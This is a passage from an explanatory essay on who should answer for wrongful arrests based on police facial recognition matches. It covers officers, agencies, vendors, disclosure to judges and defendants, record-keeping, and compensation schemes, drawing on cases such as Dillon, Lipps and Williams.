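The officer who makes the arrest may deserve little of the blame. The sheriff's deputy from another county who arrested Dillon and the US Marshals who arrested Lipps were carrying out warrants and had no obvious reason to suspect a false match. But when the match comes from a live camera, the officer in the street makes the final decision and should have to explain it, including why they continued the stop after seeing the person's documents.

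Dillon's account doesn't mention anyone approving the search. The sergeant apparently ran it with a poor photograph because another department had sent out a bulletin. Someone who had to approve the search could have asked for the original video.

A detective's negligence does not excuse the agency, because blaming one does not reduce the other's responsibility. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs a database of more than 38 million images that at least 196 agencies could search in 2022. When Dillon sued it as well, the office replied that its training is clear that results are never "matches", and that liability for treating a result as grounds for arrest "rests solely with any officer who did so". His amended complaint no longer names the office as a defendant. But an agency that runs a shared database can withdraw access or demand to know what happened to each lead, and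 could fairly be asked why it had not.

Vendors protect themselves in a similar way. Clearview AI, the face search company, states that its reports are not admissible in court, but police use them in investigations, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. The disclaimer is sensible advice, but it also lets the company sell a tool for finding suspects without having to defend the results. A vendor should be liable if it concealed error rates or encouraged police to use images that its software could not handle, but not if a detective ignored an alibi.

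Sometimes it is unclear who made the match. Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland. The ACLU's (2026) complaint letter to one of the police departments quotes a memo from a bank's fraud investigator. According to the memo, someone responded to a fraud alert by suggesting Williams, whom they had identified using facial recognition software. A comparison of her arrest photographs with the bank's footage then seemed to confirm the match, and the bank passed her name to a detective. The human check took place outside the police, who would have needed to ask which software produced the match and who compared the faces.

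### Telling judges and defendants

Maryland police hid that they had relied on facial recognition when they applied for a warrant to arrest Kimberlee Williams, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Willie Allen Lynch was tried in Florida after a low-confidence match, and he did not get enough information before trial to contest the match. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran that search in 2015, eight years before the search that led to Dillon.

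In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the state must tell criminal defendants whether and how it used facial recognition, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that filed arguments in the case. The judges declined to set a rigid checklist, but said basic information would usually be the minimum needed for a fair trial.

The ruling would help someone like Lynch, but it would do less for Lipps, who spent months in jail before her lawyer obtained her release, and nothing for a person whom police question but never charge. For them, what police tell the judge who issues the warrant matters more. An application could include the search image, the number of candidates, their scores, the name of the person who compared the faces, and any evidence against the match. A judge who saw Dillon's photograph beside a dim picture of a computer screen might well have asked for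 more. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

Judges can enforce disclosure by excluding evidence. In an Ohio murder case, police obtained a search warrant after Clearview's software had pointed to a man named Tolbert. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* says that the detective concealed the use of facial recognition. The trial judge ruled the warrant invalid and excluded what police had found. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that the match was only one part of a larger investigation.

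Excluding evidence gives police a strong reason to be candid, but it may let a murderer go free. It also does little for innocent people, since a search of their homes usually finds nothing to exclude. Fan (2025), in *Suspecting with Data*, argues that lawyers have focused too much on whether such searches are constitutional and too little on the rules of evidence, which could reduce secrecy and counter the belief that machines don't make mistakes. Requiring police to disclose how they found a suspect would help both innocent and guilty defendants.

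Disclosure is only possible if somebody keeps records. Dillon says the officer never documented their phone call, and that the sergeant's email did not say how many candidates the software had returned. An agency should keep the search image, the full candidate list, the software version, the threshold and the reviewer's reasons at least until any prosecution or lawsuit is over. If the records are missing, courts could presume they would have supported the person arrested, so that an agency is not better protected for having failed to keep them.

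### Complaints and compensation

The costs of a wrongful arrest come immediately, but a lawsuit is slow to provide redress. More than two years after his arrest, Dillon is still pursuing his case, seeking damages and changes to police policy, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported that mistakes by Florida police cost one innocent man $45,000.

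Compensation also affects how carefully police check matches. Suppose that extra enquiries cost c for each match and prevent a wrongful arrest with probability p. If a victim has a probability q of winning compensation L, the enquiries save the police money only when

p × q × L > c

Suppose enquiries to check a match cost $200 and would prevent one wrongful arrest in every 500 matches, and compensation for a wrongful arrest is $300,000. If every victim received it, the enquiries would save an average of $600 per match, three times their cost. If only one victim in ten did, they would save $60, and a police department that cared only about money would skip them. These figures are invented, but obstacles such as secrecy and qualified immunity reduce the share of victims who are compensated, which weakens the incentive to check.

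One solution would be to make the agency pay the victim a fixed sum for each day in jail whenever a false match leads to an arrest, without requiring proof of negligence. At $1,000 a day, Lipps would have received $108,000 for her time in the Tennessee jail alone. She could still sue for the loss of her home. The agency would have a reason to prevent every false arrest, including those for which no officer was clearly to blame. It might also have a reason to deny that the software was involved, which is another argument for compulsory records.

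A complaints body could help people whose losses are too small for a lawsuit, such as someone police stop for half an hour because of a live alert. It would need access to the alert and the power to order an apology, a payment or the removal of a photograph from a watchlist. It should also publish its findings, so that a force can't treat repeated complaints about the same fault as isolated incidents.

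Money doesn't restore the reputation of someone wrongly arrested. Dillon's mugshot stayed online long after prosecutors dropped the charge of luring a child, and strangers still ask him about it. It took nearly a year and the ACLU's help to clear the arrest from his record. The police could have applied to clear it themselves as soon as they knew they had the wrong man.
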